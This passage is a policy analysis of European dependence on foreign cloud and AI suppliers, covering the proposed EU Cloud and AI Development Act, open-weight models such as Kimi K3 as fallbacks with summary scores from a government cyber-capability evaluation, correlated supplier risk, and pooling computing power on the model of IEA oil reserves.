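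The European Union is trying to reduce its dependence through rules on who may supply its public sector. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. EU countries would assess the risks of their public services and decide which of four "Union assurance levels" each service needs from its cloud provider. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains the criteria.

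| Level | May a foreign company control the provider? | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | An EU company; data and machines in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | Staff and support in the EU; protection against foreign access, disruption and sanctions; a plan for replacing foreign software |
| 3 | No, except from countries the Commission approves | Staff who are EU citizens |
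| 4 | No | European control over how the software develops |

Under level 2, a provider with an American parent would have to show that the parent cannot make it apply American sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. It would also have to show that no foreign state can interrupt or degrade the service. Few subsidiaries of American companies could meet a strict reading of these tests, so much will depend on what auditors accept as proof. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) nevertheless expect level 2 to leave room for sovereign clouds that involve the big American companies.

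A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting since 2021, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese providers from every level. The concern is legitimate, because a government that learns of a flaw early can use it for spying. But an American provider that could cut off service to a European hospital would still qualify for level 1.

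The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on a text. Parliament presented a report on it in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A European Parliament briefing of 18 November still listed it as legislation in progress. According to the briefing, several European groups support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

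### How independent would a European-owned cloud be?

The European Commission argues that the market alone will not solve the problem. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies now have more than 70 per cent. The Commission worries that a foreign government's decision could interrupt services, and hopes that public contracts will give European companies enough customers to grow.

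European ownership would deal with the fastest kind of cut-off. If Washington sanctioned a French hospital, an American company would have to stop serving it, but a French-owned company with its own staff and data centres could legally keep the hospital's records online. The French company might still stop out of fear, as the Dutch provider ProcoliX reportedly did with the International Criminal Court.

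Domestic ownership does less to reduce dependence on foreign software updates. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the French cybersecurity agency has acknowledged the limits of its label for S3NS and Bleu, which depend on Google's and Microsoft's technology. Under the new criteria, either might reach level 3 if it had a plan for replacing the American software. Neither could reach level 4 as long as Google and Microsoft controlled the software's development.

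The criteria at every level cover software and expressly exclude hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips. Warso and Irion want the law to cover critical hardware too. The Commission had a practical reason to exclude hardware, since a cloud with no critical dependence on foreign chips is not yet realistic in Europe. But the proposal also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would mean buying many more chips, mostly from American companies. The Commission's longer-term answer is to fund AI servers with processors designed and made in Europe.

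It is also unclear how the criteria would treat AI models. The criteria's definition of software comes from an earlier EU law, which describes it as computer code, and a model's weights are not code in the ordinary sense. A European cloud might reach level 4 while offering an American or Chinese model. That would be fairly safe if the cloud held the weights, but if it only passed questions on to a model hosted abroad, the foreign developer could still stop the service.

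Strict rules would also leave buyers with fewer choices. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that such rules could push institutions towards certified providers that cannot handle demanding AI work. But the rules may affect only a minority of services, because Warso and Irion put about 70 per cent of public-sector activities at level 1. Services at that level could stay with an American company's European subsidiary and remain exposed to an American order.

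The exception at level 3 creates a different risk. As Warso and Irion point out, the Commission could approve a foreign country after the law passes. The United States could demand approval in trade talks and back that demand with the leverage the law is supposed to reduce.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is the cheapest protection against losing access to a hosted one. Once a hospital has downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, though the developer can withhold the next version. China is reportedly considering limits on overseas access to its best models, which could end the supply of new Chinese weights. For now, the US government seems less restrictive toward open models, since its unpublished rules for vetting new models reportedly exempt the cheaper ones.

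Developers can also restrict use through licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds permission from companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that other companies build with it. The model would still run on a European company's machines, but the company's lawyers would probably not allow it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A ministry should check such terms before it includes a model in its emergency plans, and keep a copy of the licence with the weights.

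A fallback also has to be good enough for the job. The July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) shows how much a security agency might lose by switching to that model from the best American ones.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws it used to run any code it wanted | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

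The simulated network had about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network, so the result does not mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected hospital. The testers called their results preliminary, and could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

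Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on the browser flaws, compared with Kimi K3's 32 per cent, and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the British institute's finding that the gap between open and closed models at hacking had shrunk during the year. In August Z.ai claimed that its newer GLM-5.3 rivalled the top American models.

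These tests suggest that open models are a better fallback for routine work than for the hardest tasks. A tax office could probably check returns with Kimi K3 for months without much trouble, but a security agency would be at a disadvantage from the first day if its opponents had better models. The tests are weak evidence of how well open models read X-rays, so a hospital would have to test them on its own scans.

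These releases also help attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and criminals can download it as easily as hospitals can. A government that wants developers to keep publishing weights as insurance has to accept some of that risk. It could reduce the risk by supporting a short delay before publication, as with GLM-5.3, so that defenders can fix flaws first.

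### When two suppliers count as one

A second supplier helps only if the event that stops the first does not also stop the second. Suppose each of two services has a 5 per cent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that both are cut off that year is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. If 4 of those 5 percentage points come from the same government cutting off both services at once, the chance is about 4 per cent, or one in 25. The ministry would then be paying for a second service that lowers its risk of losing access only from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent.

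| Two services | What they share | Could one American order stop both at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | American law | Yes |
| Claude and a French model on Microsoft's cloud | American law | Yes |
| Claude and a French model on a French cloud | Probably some American chips and software | Not directly, though the French company might stop out of fear |
| Claude and Kimi K3 on the ministry's own Nvidia chips | American control over chip exports | No, but the ministry might be unable to replace its chips |
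| Claude and a Chinese model on a Chinese cloud | Very little | No, but Beijing could stop the second |

The last pair is the most independent, but it lets two governments interrupt the ministry's work and read some of its data, and it can annoy both of them. For a hospital, the fourth pair is probably the best compromise, because a chip shortage would take years to become serious.

Governments can also use machines with different owners. According to Chatham House, Britain's AI action plan divides computing power into machines that the public sector owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and foreign machines that partners provide. This division is most useful if hospitals and other essential services get priority on the public machines and work that can wait runs on the foreign ones.

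### Could countries pool computing power as they pool oil?

Oil-importing countries responded jointly to a similar dependence after Arab states restricted exports in 1973. They founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) the next year and agreed to hold emergency stocks, which must now equal at least 90 days of net oil imports. Each country keeps its own stock, and members decide together when to release oil, as they did twice in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The stocks give each member time to respond if its supply is cut, and an exporter that threatens one member has to consider the reserves of all of them.

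A reserve of computing power would differ in several ways.

| | Oil | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Lasts for many years in tanks or caverns | An unused hour is gone |
| Ageing | Slow | Chips fall behind and eventually fail |
| Substitution | Refineries can switch between many kinds of crude | Software may need changes and new safety approval |
| Supplier's control after delivery | Little | Export rules may still limit who uses the chips |
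| Place of the biggest supplier | Arab exporters were outside the IEA | The United States would be both an obvious member and a likely source of a cut-off |

The most serious difference between stored oil and pooled chips may be the control the supplier keeps after the sale. A country can burn oil from a tank in Rotterdam without the exporter's permission. But it might hesitate to lend its Nvidia chips to a neighbour under American sanctions, for fear of losing its own next delivery, so a pool could fail just when a member needed it.

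Countries can hold computing capacity in reserve without leaving chips idle, which makes storage less of an obstacle. Public supercomputers spend much of their time on research that can wait a few weeks. A country could agree in advance to pause that research in an emergency and run another member's hospital systems instead. Keeping this capacity in reserve would cost little until an emergency came.

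Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 chips to keep essential services running. Separate reserves would total 10,000 chips. A shared reserve of 2,000 would be enough if no more than two countries ever lost their supply at once. But an order like the one in June 2026 would hit all ten, and each would get only 200 of the 1,000 chips it needed. Pooling therefore works well when one member loses its supply but badly when all of them do. Members whose hospitals already held a working model locally would need less from the pool in either case.

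The EU's proposed cloud law contains a modest version of this idea. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes a "EuroCloud Federation" that would let EU institutions and national public bodies share cloud resources. To work as an emergency reserve, the federation would need rules on whose work stops first and software that members had already tested on each other's machines.

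Models are easier to share than computing power, because every member can keep a complete copy. If the ten countries split the cost of a $111 million training run equally, each would pay about $11 million. A member that later quarrelled with the others would keep its copy but would not receive the next version. The countries would still have to agree on the model's languages, safeguards and purposes, and find a supplier for the chips.

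Supplier states are setting up their own joint arrangements. In July Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Many see it as a rival to American-led efforts such as Pax Silica. A dependent country can ask of either arrangement what it would still have if the leading state stopped cooperating. Model weights and chips on its own territory would protect it better than membership and a hosted account.
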